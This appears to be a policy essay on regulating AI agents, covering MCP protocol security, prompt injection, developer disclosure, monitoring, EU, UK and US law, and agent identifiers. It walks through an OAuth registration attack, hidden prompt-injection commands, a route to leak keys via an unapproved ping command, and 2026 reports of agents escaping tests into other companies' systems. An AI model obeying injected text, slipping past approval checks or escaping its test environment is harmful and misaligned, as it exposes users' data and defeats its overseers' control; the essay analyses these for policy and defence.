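In March 2025 the protocol added optional support for OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". OAuth lets someone give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. The app must usually register with the service first. Because thousands of unfamiliar apps might connect to an MCP server, the protocol's specification recommended *dynamic client registration*, which lets an app register itself automatically.

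Suppose a thief uses this method to register an app called "Calendar Helper" with a note-taking service, and lists his own website as the place to send approvals. He emails a link to one of the service's users. She sees the service's genuine login page and approves the request. The service then sends a one-time code to the thief's website, and he exchanges it for access to her notes. A careful service would restrict where approvals can go and show the user the destination, but many MCP developers lacked the expertise to set this up.

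Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that used OAuth. All of them had at least one security flaw, and 115 (96.6 percent) had a flaw in the registration method.

The figure covers only a subset of MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues began with 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of that group advertised automatic registration. They then dropped duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may have been better protected. They did not carry out any attack that would have reached real users' data, so they counted weaknesses rather than thefts.

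A larger group, 3,233 of the live servers (about 41 percent), had no login, so anyone who connected could use the tools. Most of those the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a business had meant to keep internal.

In November 2025 the protocol's preferred method changed to one in which an app identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes its details. Automatic registration remained as a fallback. In July 2026 the project formally deprecated automatic registration, meaning that new software should not use it. According to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), it is still available for login services that don't support the replacement, but the project has promised to remove it in a later version.

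A thief can keep using automatic registration wherever a server still accepts it, even if every legitimate app has stopped using it. Web servers that still accepted the obsolete encryption method SSLv2 had the same problem. Removing a method from the protocol won't remove it from servers that nobody updates.

The July release also provides evidence against the lock-in view. It removed the opening exchange that every MCP connection had used, along with the sessions that followed, so developers had to rewrite some working software. The project updated its official kits for four programming languages the same day. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, notes that the project previously had no formal policy for removing features, so breaking changes could arrive without warning.

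The new policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. This is fairer to people who have built on the protocol, but it keeps weak features available for at least another year. The project first deprecated an older way of connecting to remote servers in March 2025 and has now given users another year, so that method will stay available for at least 28 months after the first notice.

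### The dispute over local servers

An agent on a laptop starts a local MCP server by running a command from a settings file. The official kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the file can make the laptop run any program.

The security company OX Security publicised this problem in April 2026 in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. It had placed test servers in nine of 11 MCP catalogues and run commands on six live commercial services. The company proposed two ways for Anthropic to change the kits. An app could use a *manifest* (a published description of a server) to verify the server before starting it and refuse any other command, or it could run only commands on a permitted list. OX Security argued that one change would protect every product built on the kits, whereas it had to report the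 problem to individual projects more than 30 times. Tom's Hardware found that the makers of two affected products, LiteLLM and Bisheng, had released fixes, while a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf was still open.

Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected". In its view the settings file is trusted, so each app's developer must stop outsiders from changing it. Model Context Protocol's security policy also states that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it. ARMO, another security company, defended the design by comparing it to Jupyter, an everyday tool for data scientists. Jupyter has started programs from a settings file since about 2015, and nobody treats that as a critical flaw.

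The manifest proposal would also have broken the launch process for every existing local server until its author published a manifest. The work required would have grown in proportion to the number of servers. At an hour each, 50,000 servers would take 50,000 hours.

Anthropic's argument is strong when a person knowingly installs a program, but weaker when a hostile web page tricks an agent into editing its own settings, because the user never chose the new command. A list of permitted commands would have broken less than manifests, but OX Security itself found a product whose list attackers could get around by passing unexpected options to a permitted program. Neither remedy would have reached everyone, because developers don't have to use the official kits (*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, 2026).

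The Model Context Protocol has other unfinished protections. Its official catalogue put off scanning servers' code, and its security group is still working out how an app can confirm a server's identity. One unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider.

### Who decides what MCP becomes

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, still have ultimate authority over the protocol's direction. Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each have a seat on the foundation's governing board. A second tier of members shares one seat, and other members have none. By contrast, the body that maintains most internet protocols has no formal membership, and a randomly chosen committee of ten contributors appoints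 its leaders.

Bucknall and colleagues worry about the legitimacy of such a small group if MCP becomes critical infrastructure. But a regulator can negotiate much more easily with eight companies than with 50,000 water systems, and several of the eight also run the agents that most people use. These companies may still resist a change that costs them more than it saves them, even if it would save users a great deal.

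### Agents beside the earlier systems

The two rows for agents below describe what the technology allows, because late rules have not yet tested either group as they did the other systems.

| System | Who can change it | How fast | Who bears the loss | Where harm could move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Mailbox providers and everyone who runs a mail server | Years | Recipients and their providers | Text messages, social media, lookalike domains |
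| Web tracking | Browser makers and website owners | Months to years | Visitors | Tracking through a site's own cookies, fingerprinting |
| Large platforms | The platform company | Months for a new feature, years for the main feed | Users and the people they target | Smaller or foreign sites |
| Control systems | Equipment owners and manufacturers | Decades | Owners and the public they serve | Small sites with few duties |
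| Payments | Card networks and licensed firms | One to several years | Banks, shops and some customers | Online purchases, payments abroad, cryptocurrency |
| Hosted agents | The provider | Days, once a fix exists | Customers and anyone the agent affects | Self-run agents |
| Self-run agents and tool servers | Each owner | Months or years, if ever | Owners and anyone the agent affects | Copies on open-weight models |

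Hosted agents most resemble large platforms, except that they are younger and their customers can switch more easily. Providers can update the agents without visiting customers. When the new version of MCP came out in July, Cloudflare's service for building agents supported it the same day. A utility that waits for its old controllers to wear out may need decades to make a comparable change.

Software may also be getting easier to replace. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 percent of the new MCP servers published in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025. If an agent can rewrite a server in an afternoon, old servers need not stay in use as long as old factory equipment. But a server its owner has forgotten won't be rewritten, because someone still has to ask for the rewrite.

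Self-run agents and tool servers are closer to email, because they have thousands of independent operators, no common owner and little reason for any one operator to change first. Business processes built around hosted agents can become hard to change too. Suppose an insurer has 200 procedures that depend on an agent, and retesting each takes two days. Every change of model takes 400 days of work, so four changes a year take 1,600. The provider can update the agent overnight, but the insurer has good reason to ask the provider to keep the old version available. Sometimes the provider should refuse, because the old version has the flaw that the update fixes.

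A browser can attach a privacy signal to every request a person makes and is an obvious place to block trackers. Kochar and colleagues argue that agents have no equivalent. When someone asks an agent to book a trip, it may read her calendar through an MCP server and pass the job to a travel company's agent, which passes her name and dates to a hotel's agent. She usually knows only about her own agent. Its provider could limit what it shares, but could not control what the other systems do next.

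### Weaknesses inside the models

An agent's model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or email and the agent may obey it. This technique is called *prompt injection*. Developers have trained models to ignore such commands, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around the training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that attackers will always find new ways.

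The paper recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits in the software around it. If an agent that summarises email has no permission to send any, a hidden instruction to forward the inbox will fail however convincing it is. But an agent's job can change with each sentence its user types, so it is hard to decide in advance what to permit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running *ping*, a simple network test that an attacker could use to leak a programmer's secret keys.

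Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-style agents, one of them designed mainly for security. All four mixed trusted instructions with untrusted material and enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level as the software that read the input. Established operating-system techniques could fix many of these faults, but some of the agents' abilities remain insecure by design. One of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment because rebuilding the agent is difficult and error-prone. This is like putting a gateway in front of an old factory controller, and it has a similar limit because the restrictions provide no way to check whether an allowed action is what the user wanted.

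Bucknall and colleagues note that frequent model updates can make agents safer or less safe. A provider can strengthen a hosted model for everyone, whereas no comparable update can make people less gullible. But a new model may also fall for tricks that the old one resisted, so a safety test from March may be a poor guide to the agent in use in June.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of their 30 agents, such as test results and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

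Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself. Reports on the underlying model are less useful, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools and permissions. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. The agents from Manus and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had information in only one.

These gaps don't prove that the developers skipped the tests. The researchers used public documents up to the end of 2025, and only four developers sent them substantive comments. But customers comparing products, and regulators with no power to demand more, have to rely on what is public. They can't scan an agent's safety testing from outside, the way the US government scanned its agencies' email settings.

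Control over running agents also varies. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but documented none for four that act without supervision. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once. A company that finds one agent sending wrong invoices might have to halt the ones answering customers too.

Websites and other services often can't recognise AI agents. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs each request with a cryptographic key, much as DKIM signs an email. Without such signatures, websites and banks would find it hard to block harmful agents, because they could not reliably tell one company's agent from another's, or from a person.

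### The state of monitoring

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators and AI developers are counting on monitoring that is not yet mature. A bank that uses agents to sign up customers would need to record every tool the agents used and every decision they made. Storing and processing these records is expensive, and other companies hold parts of them that they do not share. The records also have no common format, so an investigator might have to piece together several incompatible ones.

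The cost of automatic checking can fall. Anthropic's filters for spotting rule-breaking in a model's output once added 23 percent to computing costs. The company cut that to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious cases.

The labour of human review is harder to reduce. If a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the software flags 1 percent of them, reviewers have 1,000 alerts to judge. At five minutes each, that is 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore suggest monitoring agents according to the damage they could do, with more attention to an agent checking loan applications than to one summarising meetings. The electricity standards sort equipment in a similar way, and left many small sites with little protection. A company that ranks its agents could likewise put too little monitoring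 on hundreds of minor ones that share a model and fail together.

Regulators who cannot observe AI agents directly can still monitor the tools that agents use. Stein's method, which he tried out with Britain's financial authorities, tracks new public tools that let agents move money. Tracking public tools can give early warning. For example, an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered its own calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI did. But the method covers only public tools, so it would miss those that a bank builds for itself.

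## Rules for AI agents already in use

A regulator who spots a risky agent still needs the legal power to act. Few laws mention AI agents, but data protection law covers an agent that reads customer records, and payments law covers one that moves money. Europe has also begun to regulate the models that most agents run on.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. It sets duties for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that supply general-purpose models, and for companies that supply or use AI in areas it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and lending. An agent that answers a bank's customers therefore falls mainly under the rules for its model. If the bank lets it decide who gets a loan, the high-risk rules will also apply.

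Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models. It can evaluate a model and fine the supplier up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a supplier to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them. The amendment came out of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also contains the unfinished changes to the cookie rules. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

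Article 111 of the Act, as enacted in 2024, also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Commission's proposal for the amendment kept the exemption and moved its cut-off to match the new deadlines. Under those terms, a recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppliers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

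The exemption should matter less for agents than the similar one in the Cyber Resilience Act does for factory controllers, because suppliers often replace the models behind their agents. But like that exemption, it may discourage improvements. For example, a supplier might not move a recruitment agent to a newer, fairer model if the change would bring the agent under the AI Act.

### Britain applies the law it has

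Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data protection regulator, the ICO, said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for ensuring that the agents they develop or use comply with data protection law. In March, the ICO and the regulators for competition, financial services and communications agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

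On 8 October the ICO disclosed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on how data protection law should apply to agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

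The call creates no new duties. The ICO will use the answers in its guidance and in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *Next steps* describes the code as having implications for agents. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because the ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

Rijo (2026) lists the call's 30 requests for evidence in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. The regulator asks how companies keep one user's data separate from another's, how they tell people afterwards what an agent did, and how they divide responsibility when several firms' tools are involved. It also asks about logs that record an agent's identity beside each action and reveal any tampering. Without such a log, a hospital that finds patient records in the wrong place may be unable to tell which of its agents moved them, or whether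 an employee did.

### American law is unsettled

The United States has no federal law on AI agents. In early 2026, NIST, the federal standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative covers agents' security and identity and supports standards written by industry. NIST cannot require private companies to follow the resulting standards.

The government has nonetheless shown that it can take a model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order the same month called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare,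 a legal publication, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a late rule can reach deployed agents, since one order to one company took effect across every product that depended on the withdrawn models. No order could have done the same to an open-weight model. The withdrawal also shows the weakness of using a law for a purpose its drafters did not have in mind. Export law does not set safety standards for AI, so it gives developers little idea of what a model must do to stay on sale, and businesses that have built their procedures around a model cannot plan for the next withdrawal.

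The states have been more active than Congress. State legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so pre-emption still depends on Congress or the courts.

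Supporters of pre-emption can argue, as with email in 2003, that a single rule is simpler to follow. An agent booking a trip may deal with companies in five states within a minute, and its provider cannot easily follow five different rules. But pre-emption would stop evaluators from comparing the states, as CAN-SPAM did. If one state required agents to identify themselves to banks and its neighbours did not, evaluators could learn within a couple of years whether fraud fell or just moved to those states. Congress could allow such comparisons by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, though companies would lose some of the uniformity they want.

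### Agents that left their tests

Several developers reported in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had entered other companies' systems, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. On 18 September Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies, Soares notes.

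OpenAI promised stricter requirements throughout a model's life and more isolated test environments. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a monitor that checks a model's actions as they happen and blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt. Meta said it was investigating and would publish more.

These accounts come from the companies, so they cover only what the companies noticed and chose to publish. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act on an earlier incident, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI missed this requirement even though it had a well-staffed legal department.

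The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act. The Commission told Soares that duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement, and a spokesperson said that it already had "everything in place". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure, because the Act is product legislation that depends on ideas such as placing a product on the market. A model under test has not been placed on the market, even if it has entered another company's computers. The EU's Product Liability Directive poses a similar difficulty, since it lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will.

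The Commission has sent more than 30 AI providers formal requests for information about their security, outside testing and monitoring after release. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, doubts that withdrawing a model is enough, because a provider can shut down the one that misbehaved and carry on with another. He thinks regulators should spell out the precautions they can require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed the problem.

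### Identifiers tied to a responsible person

Investigators eventually traced the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry about cases that nobody can trace, for instance because a criminal has covered his tracks. After an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, industry and standards bodies, they proposed a system of agent identifiers.

Suppose Maria wants an agent to manage her small firm's travel. She registers it with an independent registry, which confirms her identity and issues a code. When the agent books a room, it shows the hotel the code, which works like a licence plate. The hotel cannot learn Maria's name from it but can ask the registry whether it is valid, though it might not check for a cheap booking. If the agent asks a bank to move $50,000, the bank can demand more details from the agent's profile, such as who owns it, what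 she has authorised it to do, which model it uses and what tests that model has passed. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

Unlike cars, agents can copy themselves, which makes them harder to identify. Maria's agent might make 50 copies of itself to compare hotels and delete them a second later. If all the copies share one identifying code, no one can tell from the log which copy made a mistake. If each copy has its own code, the registry must record where the copy came from and what authority it inherited.

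How such a rule would fare depends on the five questions that divide the three views.

A rule can reach a party able to stop the harm if the agent is hosted, because the provider knows its customers' accounts, controls every request the agents send, and could attach an identifier to all of them. A self-run agent may have no provider, and a user who can edit the software can delete the identifier. The rule would then have to bind the businesses that agents deal with, such as banks and companies that rent out AI chips, by requiring them to refuse agents without identifiers. Hadfield has proposed a similar check for models since 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered one, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. She leaves open whether a firm that downloads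 an open-weight model for its own use should have to check.

A bank can refuse an unidentified agent only if it can tell it is dealing with an agent, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like its owner. The rule would therefore work best for activities that already involve strong identity checks, such as opening an account, and would hardly work for reading a website.

Identifiers for AI agents reduce harm by making owners answer for what their agents do. They don't prevent harmful acts directly. A hidden instruction in an email can trick a registered agent as easily as an unregistered one, and a criminal can register with a stolen identity, just as he can authenticate a lookalike email domain. Suppose agents cause 1,000 harmful acts a year, 800 through honest owners' mistakes and 200 through criminals. If identifiers let victims trace 720 of the 800, and owners who expect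 to pay prevent a quarter of those, the total falls by 180, or 18 percent. The number caused by criminals would hardly change. Without a law that makes the owner or provider pay, the 180 acts might not be prevented either.

Hosted agents should do better here too, because a provider that keeps compensating victims of the same fault can fix it for every customer. The owner of a self-run agent may not know how to fix it and may have no money to pay a victim.

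Hadfield and colleagues think agent identifiers could come into use without legislation, because industry standards already support most of the parts. Hosted providers have some incentive to adopt them, since websites may block traffic they cannot recognise. But only one of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied signed its requests. A large intermediary such as Cloudflare could do for agents what Gmail did for email senders, by refusing unsigned requests to the sites it protects. Anyone evaluating a law would then have to separate the law's effect from the intermediary's. The owner of a self-run agent has little reason to register unless someone blocks the agent.

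*Can agents already in use be updated without too much expense or work?* A hosted provider could add signatures in one update. If ten providers each spent $2 million, the total would be $20 million, however many customers they had. If 300,000 people ran their own agents and each needed two hours to register and update, the total would be 600,000 hours, and many would never do it. Placing the duty on banks would avoid most of that work, because only owners who want their agents to use a bank would have to register.

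*Who pays, and does the harm move?* Hosted providers would pass the cost to customers, and the smallest providers might struggle to cover it, as Bluesky did with age verification. Criminals would switch to self-run agents that pose as people, and businesses might respond by asking everyone to prove they are human. If a bank added a ten-second check to 50 million logins a month, its customers would spend about 139,000 hours a month on it. Registries would also accumulate records of what people's agents do, so a breach could cause further harm, which is why Hadfield and colleagues want registries to hold as little data as possible.

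These answers support requiring identifiers for bank accounts and large payments, but not for every website visit. The narrower rule would cover most hosted agents cheaply and give owners of self-run agents a reason to register. A universal rule would burden honest users, and criminals would ignore it.

### Four other proposals

**Recurring reports.** Developers already publish test results when they release a model. Hadfield and colleagues want them to also publish a *model deployment card* every three months, describing how the model behaves in use. It would cover misuse by customers, attempts to get around safeguards, and any attempts by models used inside the company to escape or cheat on tasks. Regulators or auditors could see details that the public could not. Developers already collect most of this information, so the reports should cost little to produce.

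The figures would need careful definitions. Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks, and 50 of each company's tasks involve an escape attempt. One company monitors every task and reports 50. The other monitors a tenth of its tasks and reports five, so it looks ten times safer. If the card omits the number of tasks checked, a company could look safer by monitoring less.

Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to test whether a person's privacy choices could travel with her data from one agent to the next. In one, a user asks her agent to plan a trip to Japan. The agent attaches the Global Privacy Control signal to every message it sends to other agents and every call it makes to an MCP server. The server then does not save the trip to her profile or read her history, and she receives the same itinerary as she would have without the signal.

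In another prototype, an agent researched a phone across eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging its visits, but the AI provider's software, which sat between the agent and the publishers, kept almost the same log as before. The signal also becomes less reliable with each company it passes through. If each of four companies in a chain has an 80 percent chance of obeying it, the chance that all four obey is only 41 percent. Kochar and colleagues therefore want agents to pass on only the data a task requires, which protects people even from companies that ignore the signal. Current products fall well short of that, and only 14 of 29 offered a way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising.

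**Payment limits.** Banks and card networks could restrict what an agent may buy, how much it may spend and how quickly. They could also freeze accounts linked to harmful agents. If Maria gives her agent a $200 limit for train tickets, a thief who tricks the agent can take at most $200 of the $5,000 in her account. Demand for such limits will probably grow. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 42 percent of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one category.

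They also fear that limits could drive harmful agents to cryptocurrency, where there is no bank to check identities or reverse a payment. Some British scams may have moved there after the reimbursement rule began. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly asks for it. Hosted providers could do that for all their customers, but someone running an open-weight model could train the refusal out.

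**Verified tool servers.** An agent's software could refuse to connect to an MCP server unless a trusted catalogue had confirmed who published it. That would stop a thief from offering a server in a bank's name. It would not have stopped the unofficial Postmark server, which turned malicious only after people had come to rely on it. One of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes partly addresses this problem by checking each tool against a record of what the user agreed to, though it would still allow a familiar tool that changes its behaviour. When an update quietly added an email sender and a tracker, the prototype kept both off until the user approved them.

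| Proposal | Who would have to act | Would harm fall? | Would it come without a law? | Cost for agents already in use | Where harm could move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurring reports | A few model providers | Only if buyers or regulators act on them | Possibly, if one large provider starts | Low | Self-run agents, which nobody reports on |
| Privacy signals | The agent's provider and each company it passes data to | Where recipients obey | Unlikely, given the fate of Do Not Track | Moderate, since each server must recognise the signal | Companies outside the laws that back the signal |
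| Payment limits | Banks and card networks | Probably, for theft through tricked agents | Partly, because banks bear some losses | Low | Cryptocurrency |
| Verified tool servers | Catalogues and makers of agent software | For impostors, less for trusted servers that turn bad | Partly | High for servers whose owners have moved on | Unlisted servers |

Payment limits look the most promising of the four, because licensed firms would apply them and can count the losses. Recurring reports would do less on their own, but they cost little, and regulators would need them to judge the other three.

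### Enforcing existing law first

People who favour restraint can make a good case from the events of 2026. The ICO spent two years examining how AI companies handle personal data, and used laws that predate AI agents to secure changes, or promises of changes, from ten of them, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The Commission would have learned about the RubyGems incident on time if OpenAI had obeyed its existing reporting duty. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the Commission already has the legal powers and should give its AI Office the staff, expertise and political backing to use them.

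Hadfield and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out, when discussing proposals to let agents sue and be sued, that ordinary negligence, property and company law can already make someone responsible for an agent's actions. Making the agent a legal person could even help its owner avoid liability.

CAN-SPAM shows the risk of passing rules without the money to enforce them. If a legislature adds five new duties for agents without enlarging the regulator, it may get less enforcement of each.

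But existing law assumes that someone can find the person responsible. Data protection law can punish a company whose agent leaked a customer's records, provided the victim can show which agent leaked them. Hadfield argues that courts and regulators have always relied on registers, such as those for land, births, companies and cars, and that the United States has none for AI. If she is right, enforcing existing law requires identifiers for agents, so the choice between enforcing it and passing new rules is partly a false one.

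Some of the regulators also doubt that their current powers are enough. The ICO concedes that many of the problems with agents need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy. It has told ministers that current methods of training models make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* acknowledges that advances in AI may test how regulators interpret existing rules. Enforcing the law in the meantime would at least show legislators where it falls short, which is evidence they usually lack.

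### The danger of freezing a young standard

A law written in the spring of 2025 to secure MCP servers would probably have required automatic registration for apps, which the protocol's specification then recommended and has since deprecated. Thousands of developers would have had to build a weakness into their servers. Such a mistake can last a long time once it is in a binding standard, as happened with the electricity industry's password rules.

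Waiting can also create more work. Suppose there are 70,000 servers today and will be 280,000 in two years. Adding identifier checks to an existing server takes an hour, and building them into a new one takes ten minutes. A rule today would require 70,000 hours of work on the old servers and 35,000 on the new ones, or 105,000 hours. A rule two years from now would require 280,000 hours. But if the standard changed after two years and every server needed another hour of work, the early rule would require 385,000 hours. On these figures, acting now takes less work on average as long as the chance of such a change is below 62.5 percent. MCP changed its preferred method within eight months of introducing it, so the chance may well be higher than that.

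Regulators can avoid much of this gamble by requiring a result. A rule could require a bank to trace any payment an agent makes to a responsible person within one working day and leave the method to the bank. Unlike the security of a pipeline, tracing is easy to test. A regulator could have its own agents make 200 payments and count how many the bank traced, as Levchenko and colleagues used test purchases to identify the banks that handled payments for goods sold through spam. A bank that traced 190 would meet a 95 percent standard, whichever protocol it used.

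This approach suits banks better than small developers, who may prefer to know exactly what to install. For them, a regulator could publish one approved method and review it every year, much like the pipeline directives that expire unless the Transportation Security Administration renews them. Developers who used the approved method would be safe from penalties, but they could use a better method if they had one.
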